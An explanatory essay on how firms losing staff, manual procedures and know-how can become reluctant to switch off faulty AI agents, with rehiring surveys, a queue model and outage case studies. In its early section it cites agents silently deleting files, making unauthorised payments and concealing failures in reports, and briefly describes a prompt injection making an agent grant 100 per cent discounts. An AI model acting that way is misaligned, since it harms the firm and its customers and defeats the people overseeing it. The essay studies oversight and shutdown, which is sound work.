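# Loss of human fallback capacity as a barrier to switching AI agents off

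## What switching off an AI agent leaves undone

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a firm with little step-by-step direction. Firms use agents to answer customers, process invoices and claims, write software and sort security alerts. Switch-off means stopping an agent, temporarily or permanently, from doing a task it has been doing. This is usually easy, but customers keep writing and invoices keep arriving, and the people who used to deal with them may have left the firm, or moved to other work and forgotten how. Human fallback capacity is, roughly, how much of the agent's work people could take back. A firm with very little of it may be unwilling to switch an agent off, even if it can do so easily.

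An administrator can stop many office agents in seconds. Microsoft's Entra, a system for managing logins, can give each agent its own identity, as it does for each employee. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, an administrator selects the agent's identity from a list and chooses Disable, after which the agent cannot get the access tokens it needs to log in. Three access policies together block every agent in the organisation in the same way. Microsoft warns that features relying on these identities may fail, some of them silently, and recommends first running the policies in a mode that only reports what they would have blocked.

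Switching off an AI agent does not supply anyone to do its work. Bhakti Pitre, a vice-president at the software company ServiceNow, said in an interview that pulling the plug is "very easy" (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*). The hard part, Pitre said, is knowing when to do it, which takes knowledge of the business around the agent. Pitre has an interest in the point, because ServiceNow sells a product that maps which business processes depend on which agent, but it is a fair one. Even a complete map would only show a firm which work is about to stop.

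### Why a firm might need to stop one

Agents are now common enough in large firms for this question to matter in practice. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in McKinsey's annual survey, 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

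Some of these agents act with nobody checking first. In *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, in which 56 per cent said they already let some changes to live systems go through on automated tests alone, or were building towards that within a year. The figure in July was 75 per cent. The fall is probably due partly to differences in who answered, though it would also fit with firms growing warier.

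A firm may stop an agent because it makes too many errors, does things the firm never permitted, or comes under an outsider's control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists unpermitted actions such as silently editing or deleting files, making unauthorised payments, and producing reports that conceal the agent's failures. In Pitre's example of outside control, an agent is allowed to offer customers discounts of up to 10 per cent, but an attacker feeds it text containing hidden instructions (a "prompt injection") and it starts giving discounts of 100 per cent. According to *The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston, 2026), 41 per cent of organisations say an agent has led to a security incident.

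Sometimes a firm loses its agents without choosing to. The company that supplies the underlying model may have an outage or withdraw the product, or a government may order a shutdown. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in late July 2026 that would require developers to slow down, pause or turn off any AI system that threatens catastrophic harm. The bill is aimed at developers, but a firm would also lose its agents if the model they run on were suspended.

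When an outage or a legal order stops an AI agent, the firm has no choice, and its work is interrupted if it has no fallback. After errors, misconduct or a security breach, the firm can usually choose to keep the agent running, so the lack of a fallback can become a barrier to switching it off.

Most firms are probably not in this position yet. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by an average of 0.7 per cent over the next three. But a firm can keep its staff and move them to other tasks, and the old task can then become as hard to take back as if they had left.

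### Four quantities and three parts

Human fallback capacity is the volume of an agent's work that people could take over within a given time, at acceptable quality, and keep doing for a given period. A claim about fallback is hard to check if it omits the volume, quality, start time or duration, and "We could always go back to doing it by hand" omits all four.

An imaginary insurer uses an agent to settle 1,000 windscreen claims a day. Ten of the clerks who used to do this now work in the insurer's other departments, and each can settle 40 claims a day. The insurer's fallback capacity might then be 400 claims a day, with no more than two wrong payments in a hundred, starting within two days and lasting up to six weeks, when the clerks' own departments need them back. Increasing one of these quantities can reduce another. With overtime, the clerks might settle 500 claims a day, but not for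 six weeks.

Planners of backup computing have long asked similar questions about machines. Isaac's 1985 *Guide on Selecting ADP Backup Processing Alternatives* advised US federal managers on what to do when a data centre fails ("ADP" is automatic data processing). Its criteria include how much lead time a backup site needs before anyone can use it and how long it will remain available at most. Isaac points out how disruptive it is to move to a backup site and then find that another move is necessary. The insurer would have much the same problem if the agent were still off in week seven.

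Fallback capacity requires staff with the hours to do the work, as well as procedures and the system access to carry them out. The staff also need practical knowledge of how to do the task, much of which nobody has written down.

Losing any one of these parts is enough to lose the whole fallback capacity. If the insurer's ten clerks remember the job well and the manual is up to date, but the firm closed their payment system accounts when the agent took over, they can judge claims but cannot pay them. Capacity is then zero until somebody reopens the accounts. If the accounts are open but the ten clerks are recent recruits who have never handled a claim, they can follow the manual but will pay padded invoices that an experienced clerk would have queried, so they can handle almost no claims while keeping errors to two in a hundred. If no clerks are available, the manual and the accounts are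 useless. A surplus of one part does not make up for a lack of another, so ten more clerks without open accounts would add no capacity.

### Warm and cold fallback

A manual reversion occurs when people take back work from an automated system. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Ford are among the employers rehiring after AI fell short, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026). How quickly a firm can revert to manual work depends mostly on what it has kept ready.

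Disaster-recovery planners classify backup sites by how ready they are to take over. *DR Key Concepts and Definitions*, guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, distinguishes three kinds. A hot site runs around the clock, with equipment and personnel in place to take over immediately. A warm site has some or all of the equipment but needs more people, supplies or software before it can start. A cold site has space, electricity and cooling, and typically no staff.

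Two of these terms, warm and cold, can also describe human fallbacks. With a warm fallback, the firm keeps people, procedures and system access ready enough to take over within hours or days. With a cold fallback, the firm must first rebuild that capacity by hiring, training or rewriting procedures. Unlike a warm computer site, which may not have its staff yet, a warm human fallback must already have them.

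A cold fallback also shares a weakness that Isaac describes in cold computer sites. Such a site is an empty shell without computers, so nobody can run a full test in it, and the organisation that rents it has to work out how to function until the equipment arrives. Similarly, a firm with a cold fallback can't run a full test with staff it has not yet hired, and it has to work out how to function until they arrive. Isaac says manual processing may work if documented procedures duplicate the automated process, but if the procedures are outdated or missing, rewriting them may be impractical. Planners seldom expect manual processing to meet critical needs in full, and Isaac sees it mainly as a way to keep basic functions going for a short period. Isaac gave this advice when most offices still had people who remembered the paper system.

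### Repair and oversight are separate matters

Repairing the damage an agent has done is a different job from carrying on its work. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes what remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system, such as corrupted records, lost trust and people with unsettled claims. One of its cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag benefit applications as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that about 26,000 families had faced false accusations. In 2021, after the system had gone, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. A full team of caseworkers could have processed new applications in the system's place, but that would not have compensated these families.

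Doing the work by hand and correcting the agent's mistakes compete for the same people, though, since those who know the work well enough to do it are also the obvious ones to find and fix the errors. Frimpong notes that organisations tend to assume human ability will come back on its own once the system is gone, and argues that it does not. Frimpong bases this argument on earlier research into automation. The Dutch case documents harm to families and to the government's standing, but there is little evidence from it about whether caseworkers had lost their skills.

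Human oversight is easy to confuse with fallback because both involve a person. An overseer monitors the agent and can approve, reject or halt what it does. This requires some ability to recognise a bad result, whereas taking over the work requires the ability to produce good results, possibly several hundred times a day. A supervisor who approves 300 refunds in a morning by reading the agent's summaries may be unable to work out 30 without it, and may not have access to the screens needed to do so. A firm can therefore have an overseer with full authority to stop each agent, but nobody who can do the work once the agent is stopped.

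Approving an agent's work may also erode people's own skill at it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who face a stream of approval requests stop reading them closely, and as they practise the underlying task less, they become worse at judging it. Their position paper draws together other researchers' findings and does not measure the effect in firms. One remedy they propose is for overseers to regularly do the task without AI, which would also help them stay able to do the work if the agent is switched off.

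The idea goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including stepping in when something abnormal happens. But manual skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through working with it and seeing the results, so an expert who spends years watching a screen can become something like a novice again. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need to be more skilled than average and less busy. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had acquired under manual control, which later generations would not have. The paper's final irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever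 need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge's operators were still in the control room, but when an AI agent replaces a team, there may be no operator left to take over.

### The argument in four premises

The obstacle to shutdown considered here lies in the firm and does not depend on the software resisting, which is often the concern in discussions of AI shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give the closest published version of this argument in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of catastrophic risk. They write that an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical access to stop a system, yet find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, because fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures can all make stopping easier.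 Their argument mainly concerns essential services such as finance, medicine and logistics, and it rests on reasoning rather than data on firms.

For one firm and one faulty agent, the argument has four premises:

1. **The work must still get done after switch-off.** The firm cannot simply drop the task or let it wait until it has a repaired agent.
2. **Only people can do it.** No other software, and no outside supplier's system, can take the agent's place.
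3. **The firm cannot restore the people in time.** "People" here means staff with the procedures, access and know-how they need, and "in time" means before the backlog does serious damage. That might be hours for a hospital's drug orders and weeks for expense claims.
4. **The cost of the gap exceeds the harm of leaving the agent on.** The gap is the period in which the work goes undone, or people do it slowly and badly. The firm compares its cost with the harm from the faulty agent over the same period, and it may count only the harm that falls on itself.

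If all four are true, the firm leaves the agent on, even though it could disable it in seconds.

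## Staff who have left and the time it takes to replace them

How soon a firm can hand an agent's work back to people depends partly on how it lost the staff who used to do that work. It may have laid them off, left their posts empty as they quit, or ended a contract with an outside supplier. If a team has shrunk from 200 to 40, the missing 160 are easier to get back in some of these cases than in others.

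### How a team shrinks

Layoffs get the most attention. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons employers give for job cuts. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, reports that employers cited AI in 121,401 job cuts announced from January to October 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. That is roughly a fifth of all the cuts US employers announced this year, based on the share given in Tilo (2026), *AI rebounding will cost more*.

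A layoff removes many people at once, though the firm knows who they are and what each did. If it tries to rehire them within a few weeks, some will still be looking for work. But the people it laid off have good reason to distrust it, and those whose skills are most in demand will probably have found other jobs first.

Attrition is slower and attracts less notice. Suppose 3 per cent of a 200-person team leave each month and the firm replaces none of them. The team takes more than four years to shrink to 40, and by then the first leavers have been gone for four years. They left by choice, for jobs they presumably preferred, and the firm has no recent group of former staff to call back. But it can resume hiring at any time, while plenty of staff remain to train the newcomers.

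Outsourced staff work for the supplier. When the contract ends, the supplier moves them to another client or lets them go, and the firm may not have their names or the right to approach them. A new contract can still be the quickest way to replace them, because a large supplier may have a hundred experienced call handlers free at once. The new staff would need to learn the firm's products and get accounts on its systems.

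The easiest staff to recover are those who moved to another department, provided that department can spare them. Such moves may have been the usual outcome in customer service until recently. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which only 20 per cent of 321 customer service leaders had reduced headcount while adopting AI. However, the survey is more than a year old, and agents have improved greatly since.

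### A queue that 200 people cannot clear

A firm receives 10,000 customer contacts a day. Its AI agent handles 8,000 of them and staff handle the other 2,000. Each employee clears 50 a day, so the firm employs 40 people. If it switches the agent off, it needs 200 people. The 40 it has still clear 2,000 contacts a day, and the other 8,000 join a queue.

Suppose the firm takes six weeks to recruit the 160 missing staff and four weeks to train them, though a firm can substitute its own figures. The recruits start work on day 70, when the queue has reached 70 × 8,000 = 560,000 contacts.

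The firm now has the 200 people it needed, but the queue does not get shorter because they clear 10,000 contacts a day and 10,000 new ones arrive. If staff answer in order of arrival, on day 70 they will have reached the customers who wrote on day 14. Everyone who writes after day 14 also waits 56 days.

The firm temporarily needs more than 200 people to clear the queue. With *N* people, clearing it takes 560,000 ÷ (50*N* − 10,000) days.

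| People at work from day 70 | Old contacts cleared per day | Days to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | never |
| 240 | 2,000 | 280 |
| 300 | 5,000 | 112 |
| 360 | 8,000 | 70 |

Clearing the queue as quickly as it built up would take 360 people, nine times the size of the firm's team on the day of the switch-off. Once the queue was cleared, there would be no work for 160 of them.

Ramp time is the time from the decision to hire until a new worker performs at the normal level. Here it is 70 days if recruits finish their training at full speed, which is a generous assumption. If they start at 25 contacts a day and improve steadily to 50 over the following 60 days, the ramp time is 130 days and the queue grows to 680,000. Training also takes up experienced workers' time. If ten of the original 40 teach for four weeks, the firm clears 500 fewer contacts a day, which adds another 14,000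 to the queue.

Some of the new staff then leave. At 3 per cent a month, a team of 200 loses six people a month, and if each post stays empty for 70 days, about 14 posts are empty at any time. With those posts empty, the queue grows by 700 a day, so the firm has to keep recruiting ahead of its losses to keep those posts filled.

Customers who hear nothing write again, which lengthens the queue. If they send 2,000 reminders a day on top of the usual 10,000 contacts, the queue reaches 700,000 on day 70, and the 200 people then fall behind by a further 2,000 every day. The reminders add little work if the firm's software groups messages from the same customer, because one reply can then close several of them.

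Customers who give up have the opposite effect. Suppose 30 per cent of the 8,000 left over each day never pursue the matter. The queue then grows by 5,600 a day and reaches 392,000 on day 70. If 30 per cent of all customers keep giving up after that, only 7,000 contacts a day still need an answer, and 200 people can clear the queue in a little over four months, but only because 3,000 customers a day go without help. Some of those customers will solve the problem themselves, while others will cancel their accounts or ring back later. On a telephone line, most of the customers left waiting would give up, since callers hang up after minutes.

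The larger the agent's share of the work, the harder it is to return to people. If the agent handles half the contacts, the firm keeps 100 staff and has to recruit another 100 to replace it. If the agent handles 95 per cent, the firm keeps ten staff and has to recruit 190, so each of the ten would have 19 recruits to teach, compared with four in the original example.

Most of the trouble comes from the 70 days. If the 160 missing people had been working elsewhere in the firm and came back after two days, the queue would have been 16,000, and ten extra people could have cleared it in about a month.

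### What the rehiring surveys measured

Firms have been rehiring people after cuts they blamed on AI, and several surveys have tried to measure how often. The most widely quoted comes from SHL, a British company that sells tests for assessing employees. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that SHL paid the research firm Propeller Insights to question 2,036 employed adults online in June and July 2026, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in Britain. SHL published the results in October. Nineteen per cent of the Americans and 13 per cent of the British said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had later asked them back.

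The question was only about invitations to return, so the answers do not show how many people accepted, how long the employer took to ask, or whether the employer stopped using the AI. The 19 per cent is a share of all the American respondents, most of whom AI had not replaced, but Hong's headline presents it as nearly 20 per cent of American workers "replaced by AI" being asked back.

SHL's figure of 19 per cent looks too high as a share of all workers. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov survey 1,250 employed Americans at almost the same time, and only about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). It is hard to see how six times as many people could have been replaced and then invited back. Perhaps some of SHL's respondents counted losing part of their work, or changing roles,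 as being replaced. Both surveys also left out anyone still out of work. SHL's figure is therefore a poor guide to how common rehiring is.

Its findings on what workers would want in return for going back are more useful. Of the workers AI had replaced, 51 per cent would want a substantial pay rise, 42 per cent would want guarantees of job security, and 40 per cent would want openness about how the firm would use AI in their role. Eight per cent would not go back under any circumstances. If these answers come only from people who had been replaced and asked back, they are based on about 330 respondents.

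At a refusal rate of 8 per cent, only about 13 of the 160 missing people would refuse to return to the firm. That rate may understate refusals, because telling a pollster that one might return involves no commitment. Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice-president at SHL, says in an Associated Press article by Bussewitz (2026), *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants ...*, that many people do not want to return to a company that laid them off.

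Employment records show that far fewer people actually go back. Visier, a workforce analytics company, examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that employers rehire about 5.3 per cent of the people they lay off. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that this rate had been fairly stable since 2018, with a recent rise. At that rate, eight or nine of the 160 would return. Most of these employers probably never asked, so a firm that tried hard could rehire more, but it would be unwise to plan on getting nearly everyone back.

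Employer surveys count posts, and a refilled post may be held by a complete newcomer. In a July 2026 survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, which earns money when companies hire, 32 per cent of US hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI said they later had to reinstate the same or similar ones. The Canadian figure was 34 per cent, from a survey of 1,365 hiring managers covered in Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*, on the company's website, shortens the finding to "3 in 10 employers", which readers could easily mistake for a share of all employers.

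Robert Half also asked the US managers who reinstated roles why they had done so. Forty per cent said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, 39 per cent pointed to increased business demand, and 38 per cent said the work needed more human oversight and quality control than expected. A growing firm may need more people even if its AI works perfectly, so some of these hires don't show that the AI had failed.

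Of these surveys, only the one by Careerminds, which sells support services for laid-off workers, asked about timing. Careerminds surveyed HR leaders at companies that had made AI-driven layoffs. Of these companies, 35.6 per cent had rehired for more than half of the roles they cut, and another 32.7 per cent for between a quarter and a half. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds*, 17.8 per cent of the HR leaders said their organisation had rehired within three months, a further 52.1 per cent within six, and only 2.1 per cent said it had taken more than a year.

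These periods end at the rehiring, before any training, so they are not ramp times. They also seem to start at the layoff, and so include the time the firm took to realise it needed people. They do suggest that this kind of recovery takes companies months. In the example, six months without the missing staff would leave nearly 1.5 million contacts in the queue.

Some rehiring is normal after any round of cuts. In an earlier Careerminds survey of 600 people about layoffs of all causes, reported by HR Dive, nearly half said their organisation had rehired for up to a quarter of the lost roles within a year. The rehiring figures for AI-related layoffs are higher, but because the two surveys asked about different kinds of layoffs, the gap is only a rough guide to how much extra rehiring AI caused.

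The cost of rehiring is less clear. In the AI survey, 30.9 per cent of organisations found that it had cost more than the layoffs saved. Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30 per cent of the workers AI replaced, probably at greater cost. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reports that Forrester, another research firm, expects employers to reverse half of all AI layoffs, but by hiring offshore or at lower wages. Both forecasts could come true, because a firm that wants the same people back will probably have to pay them more, while a new worker in a cheaper country costs less but has to learn the job first.

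### Ford and Commonwealth Bank

Ford spent about three years hiring some 350 experienced engineers after relying too heavily on AI for quality control. It disclosed the hiring in June, and Charles Poon, a vice-president at Ford, admitted that the company had expected too much of AI on its own (Quartz, 2026). *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the recruits included former employees and people from suppliers, and that part of their job was to train younger colleagues.

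In a statement carried by Motor1, Ford said it had added more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Some of them therefore never left, and Ford did not say how many came back. It also did not attribute the shortage of experienced engineers to earlier cuts made for AI. Press accounts often go beyond this statement by presenting the additions as Ford rehiring workers it had replaced with AI.

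Ford did not return to manual inspection. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI, combined with its engineers' expertise, had been an important part of the company's quality gains. Because Ford added people while keeping its AI system on, its experience is only indirect evidence about switching one off. Ford added about ten specialists a month. It might have added them faster in an emergency, but a manufacturer that had to shut down an automated inspection system would need them in the first week.

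In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 customer service jobs and use AI instead, and called the original decision an "error", according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026). A firm that cancels a cut before the staff have left has nobody to recruit or train, and pays only the wages it had hoped to save. If it changes its mind six months later, it may have to advertise the jobs and start again. The bank's reversal is therefore better evidence for checking an agent's performance before letting people go than for how easily a team can be rebuilt afterwards.

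### Whether AI took the jobs

Many of the layoffs that firms attribute to AI may have had other causes. If so, firms have lost less fallback capacity to AI than the headline figures imply. According to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 59 per cent of 1,000 hiring managers surveyed by the careers website Resume.org said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints.

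Workers seldom blame AI either. The polling company Gallup asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff in early 2026 to give the main reason in their own words, and James and Pendell report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* that 1 per cent named AI or automation. They add that this may understate AI's influence, because many others mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, and a laid-off worker may never learn the reason for the decision. Dixon's figure of 3 per cent is similarly low, and nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on employment.

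The objection is probably right about the numbers. When a firm cuts staff because its sales have fallen, much of their work goes too, which leaves less for people to take back. The objection is weaker for a firm whose work continued. Suppose a firm lays off 160 people to satisfy its lenders, struggles on for six months and then gives their work to an agent. The firm has lost its human fallback even though AI did not cause the layoffs.

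The rehiring figures may also include firms that cut staff before AI could do the work. Nita Chhinzer, a management researcher at the University of Guelph, says in Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) that companies have been making cuts in expectation of savings that had not yet arrived. When such a firm hires again, it is correcting a staffing mistake, not making a manual reversion, because no agent had properly taken over the work.

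### Hiring first and switching off later

The rehiring figures are evidence against the premise that a firm cannot rebuild its staff in time, at least where it can wait a few months. Many employers have refilled posts they thought they no longer needed, and few of the workers in SHL's survey ruled out going back.

The surveys are much less informative about firms that tried to reinstate positions and failed. About two-thirds of the US managers in Robert Half's survey whose organisations had cut positions because of AI did not report reinstating any. Many of them may have been content with the AI. Others may have advertised and found nobody suitable, or decided that poor work from the AI was cheaper than a new team. The published figures do not separate these groups. Beaumont told the Associated Press that companies prefer to reverse cuts quietly, so some successful reversals may also go unreported.

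More important, a firm that hires while its AI is still running has more time than a firm that has just switched an agent off. Ford kept its AI, and many other employers seem to have done the same, since managers told Robert Half that it needed more oversight than expected. These firms could take months to hire because the work was still getting done, if imperfectly.

The firm with 10,000 contacts a day could do the same, recruiting and training the 160 people before switching the agent off on day 70, so that no queue formed. But the faulty agent would keep working for those 70 days. If it mishandled 2 per cent of its 8,000 daily contacts, it would make 160 mistakes a day and 11,200 by the time it stopped. The firm might reasonably accept small billing errors and correct them afterwards. If the agent was sending customers' bank details to strangers, the firm could hardly wait ten weeks. It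 would have to switch the agent off with only 40 people to answer 10,000 contacts a day.

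## Manual procedures that have been retired

Even if all 200 people were at their desks the morning after the switch-off, they might be unable to answer any customers, because the firm may have cancelled their software licences and its telephone number may lead straight to the agent. A manual procedure consists of everything besides people that the work needs: written steps, forms, screens built for human use, software licences, access rights, telephone queues, current records and the authority to decide. Firms tend to lose these at different times, usually because somebody had a sensible reason to stop paying for one or updating it.

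### What goes missing and how to restore it

A written manual can become useless without anyone deleting it. Suppose the insurer with 1,000 windscreen claims a day raises the customer's share of the bill from £75 to £100 and changes its glass supplier. Somebody updates the agent's instructions but not the manual, because nobody uses it. After two years the manual is wrong in a dozen places, and none of the errors are marked. To repair it, someone who understands claims has to compare all of it with the agent's instructions. That might take a few days for windscreens and much longer for commercial property.

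An insurer's claim form makes customers supply the facts a clerk needs. The insurer may drop the form once an agent handles claims, because the agent can read a rambling email with photographs attached, notice that the date of the accident is missing and ask for it within seconds. If the agent is switched off, a clerk who asks for the date may not hear back until the next day and then has to pick up the claim a second time. But the insurer can restore a web form in a day or so.

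Screens can be much harder to replace. An agent can send instructions directly to another program through an interface (an API) that has no screen. Once only agents use a system, the firm has little reason to keep its screens working, and it may buy the next system without any. Building a new screen where clerks can look up a policy, approve an amount and pay a garage could take weeks. AI coding tools shorten the programming, but the insurer would still have to test anything that pays out money.

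Suppliers often charge for business software by the user, so a firm that has lost 160 people will probably cancel 160 licences. It can normally buy them back within a day or two, unless the supplier has withdrawn the product. The firm was also right to close the staff accounts, because intruders look for unused ones, but restoring them may take longer than buying licences, since somebody has to decide what each person may see and do. The agent's permissions are a poor guide, because one agent may open, approve and pay a claim, while many firms split those steps between people to prevent fraud.

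A telephone queue is a set of rules about which staff get a call, in what order and at what hours. An AI agent that can answer every call at once needs no queue, and the firm may delete the staff groups it used. An administrator can recreate them in a few days if somebody remembers which calls need which skills.

Clerks also need to know the status of each customer's claim. An agent may keep the history of a case in its own store of past conversations and write only "in progress" on the claim file. A clerk who opens that file can't tell whether the agent has promised the customer a new windscreen on Thursday. The insurer has to extract the history in readable form, which is easy if it planned for this and hard if an outside supplier holds the store and the contract has ended.

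Finally, somebody must have the authority to approve claims. The clerks who left could perhaps approve up to £1,000, and the insurer gave that power to the agent when they went. If the clerks who take over from the agent don't have that authority, a manager has to make every decision. At four minutes each, 400 claims a day would take that manager almost 27 hours. A director can give the clerks the authority with a signature, unless the law requires a qualified person to make the decision.

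The insurer can work on all these parts at the same time, so it waits only as long as the slowest one takes. If the form takes a day, the accounts a week and the screens two months, clerks start settling claims after two months. They could start sooner with something cruder, such as a spreadsheet and a daily batch of bank transfers.

Even a perfect copy of the old procedure may no longer fit how the firm works. Frimpong calls AI-driven routines that outlast the AI system "procedural debris", as when staff go on using its categories and checklists. If the insurer's fraud team now relies on the agent's risk score to sort files, clerks who follow the old manual will send it files it cannot sort.

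### Work that people never did

Some of an agent's work has no earlier human version. A clerk who handles 40 claims in an eight-hour day spends 12 minutes on each. If the agent settles a claim in two minutes, and garages have come to expect an answer while the customer stands at the counter, hiring more clerks would not restore that service, because each claim would still take 12 minutes.

The volume of work can grow in the same way. Before it had the agent, the insurer may have checked one garage invoice in fifty for overcharging, or 20 a day. The agent checks all 1,000. It may also have replaced the standard renewal letter with a different one for each customer, drawing on years of correspondence that no clerk would have had time to read. The insurer can go back to sampling invoices and sending everyone the same letter, but somebody has to decide that less thorough work is acceptable, and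 the insurer may have to warn garages that answers will take longer.

The laboratory at the University of Vermont Medical Center ran into this problem when the hospital lost its electronic records in 2020. Staff tried to revive the paper system they had once used routinely, but it had never handled so much information. Dr Wojewoda told Paxton, who covered the outage for the pathology magazine *CAP Today*, that the hospital now creates far more information about each patient than it did "back in the paper days".

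An agent's instructions are a good starting point for a manual, but clerks could not use them as they are. They are often in plain English, unlike the code of older software, and they are current, because the agent was following them until it was switched off. But they were written for a model, so they may include long warnings about mistakes no clerk would make, such as inventing a policy number, and refer to software functions that a clerk cannot use. They may also leave out anything the model did correctly without instruction. An AI model could draft a manual from them in minutes, but someone who knows the work would have to check it, and might still miss tasks that nobody knew the agent performed.

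### Outages as natural experiments

Few accounts describe what happened inside a firm after it withdrew an AI system. Frimpong discusses an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down women's applications. No independently verified account describes how the tool affected recruiters' work after Amazon dropped it.

The closest natural experiments to switching off AI agents are sudden losses of ordinary computer systems. The cases below were all cyberattacks. The victims had no warning and could not choose to leave their systems on, and some also lost email and customer records. But they still had their staff, so these cases are a fairly good test of what happens when mainly the procedures are missing.

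### Norsk Hydro, 2019

On 19 March 2019, Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, found ransomware on its computers. Ransomware scrambles files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Hydro refused to pay, shut down its network and switched to manual work wherever it could.

Hydro's power stations and alumina operations ran as normal. Its smelters did too, but with more manual work than usual. Extruded Solutions, the division that makes aluminium parts to order, had the worst trouble. The output figures below come from Hydro's *Update on cyber attacks March 21* and its later updates of 26 March, 28 March and 12 April.

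| Date | Extruded Solutions, share of normal |
|---|---|
| 21 March | About 50 per cent |
| 26 March | 70–80 per cent in three units; the fourth, Building Systems, almost at a standstill |
| 28 March | 80–85 per cent in the three units; 40–50 per cent in Building Systems |
| 12 April | 85–90 per cent for the division |

The April figure measures the value the division created, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Hydro put the cost of the first full week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019* estimated the cost for the whole year at 650 to 750 million, which suggests that nearly half of it came in that first week.

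Most Hydro factories could keep their machines running at first, because production did not depend directly on the company network, but they were short of information. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, which draws on interviews with two Hydro managers, reports that the plants had no access to customer lists or order books, and that staff searched wastepaper baskets for printouts. A rival manufacturer told Argus Media that Hydro could not ship its metal because it lacked customers' order numbers and delivery addresses.

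One plant, at Lichtervelde in Belgium, carried on almost as usual because its sales manager, who distrusted the IT system, printed out all the orders every Monday and kept them in a ring binder. The attack came on a Tuesday, so the binder was only a day old. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes a team in Hamburg that relied on lists of 16,000 spare parts it had printed months earlier. A parts list stays useful for months, but an order book that old would have been nearly worthless, so a firm that wants usable copies of its records has to make them as often as the records change.

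The Lichtervelde account covers only one plant and comes from Hydro's own managers, who enjoy telling it. Still, Hydro's other plants suffered the same attack on the same day, so the difference is hard to attribute to luck or better security.

Hydro had also automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. Halvor Molland, its head of communication, says the company had removed a few too many buttons and learned that it made sense to restore some manual controls. Retired employees returned to help with the machines. Others knew the old paper system, according to Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*. Norwegian headlines credited the pensioners with saving Hydro, though Molland would not give them that much credit.

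Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, describe staff pulling reference manuals out of filing cabinets, and judge that manual operation and offline documents were critical in limiting the damage. Some plants set up replacement software. In Tønder, Denmark, the IT team bought a server and 25 computers, quickly programmed a new shop-floor system and taught people to use it. Molland says most of the group worked for six to eight weeks as if it had no computers.

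### The Ukrainian power distributors, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies switched to manual operation, with staff working the equipment on site instead of from a control room. They restored service after several hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and E-ISAC, which shares security information among North American electricity companies.

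The Ukrainian power companies had no plan for an attack of this kind. A US government team interviewed their staff and concluded that their experience of manual operation had let them recover quickly. The team warned that American infrastructure generally relied more on automation (ICS-CERT, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, 2016). By the date of the alert, 7 March, customers had had their power back for more than two months, but the companies were still running under constraints.

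The Office of Senator Risch (2019) said the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on older, less networked technology. Congress passed a law, partly inspired by the attack, that told the US Department of Energy to look at replacing some networked systems with simpler ones. The Ukrainian distributors may still have had manual equipment only because they had not finished automating, and probably not as a precaution. In that case, further modernisation would remove the fallback unless somebody decided to keep it.

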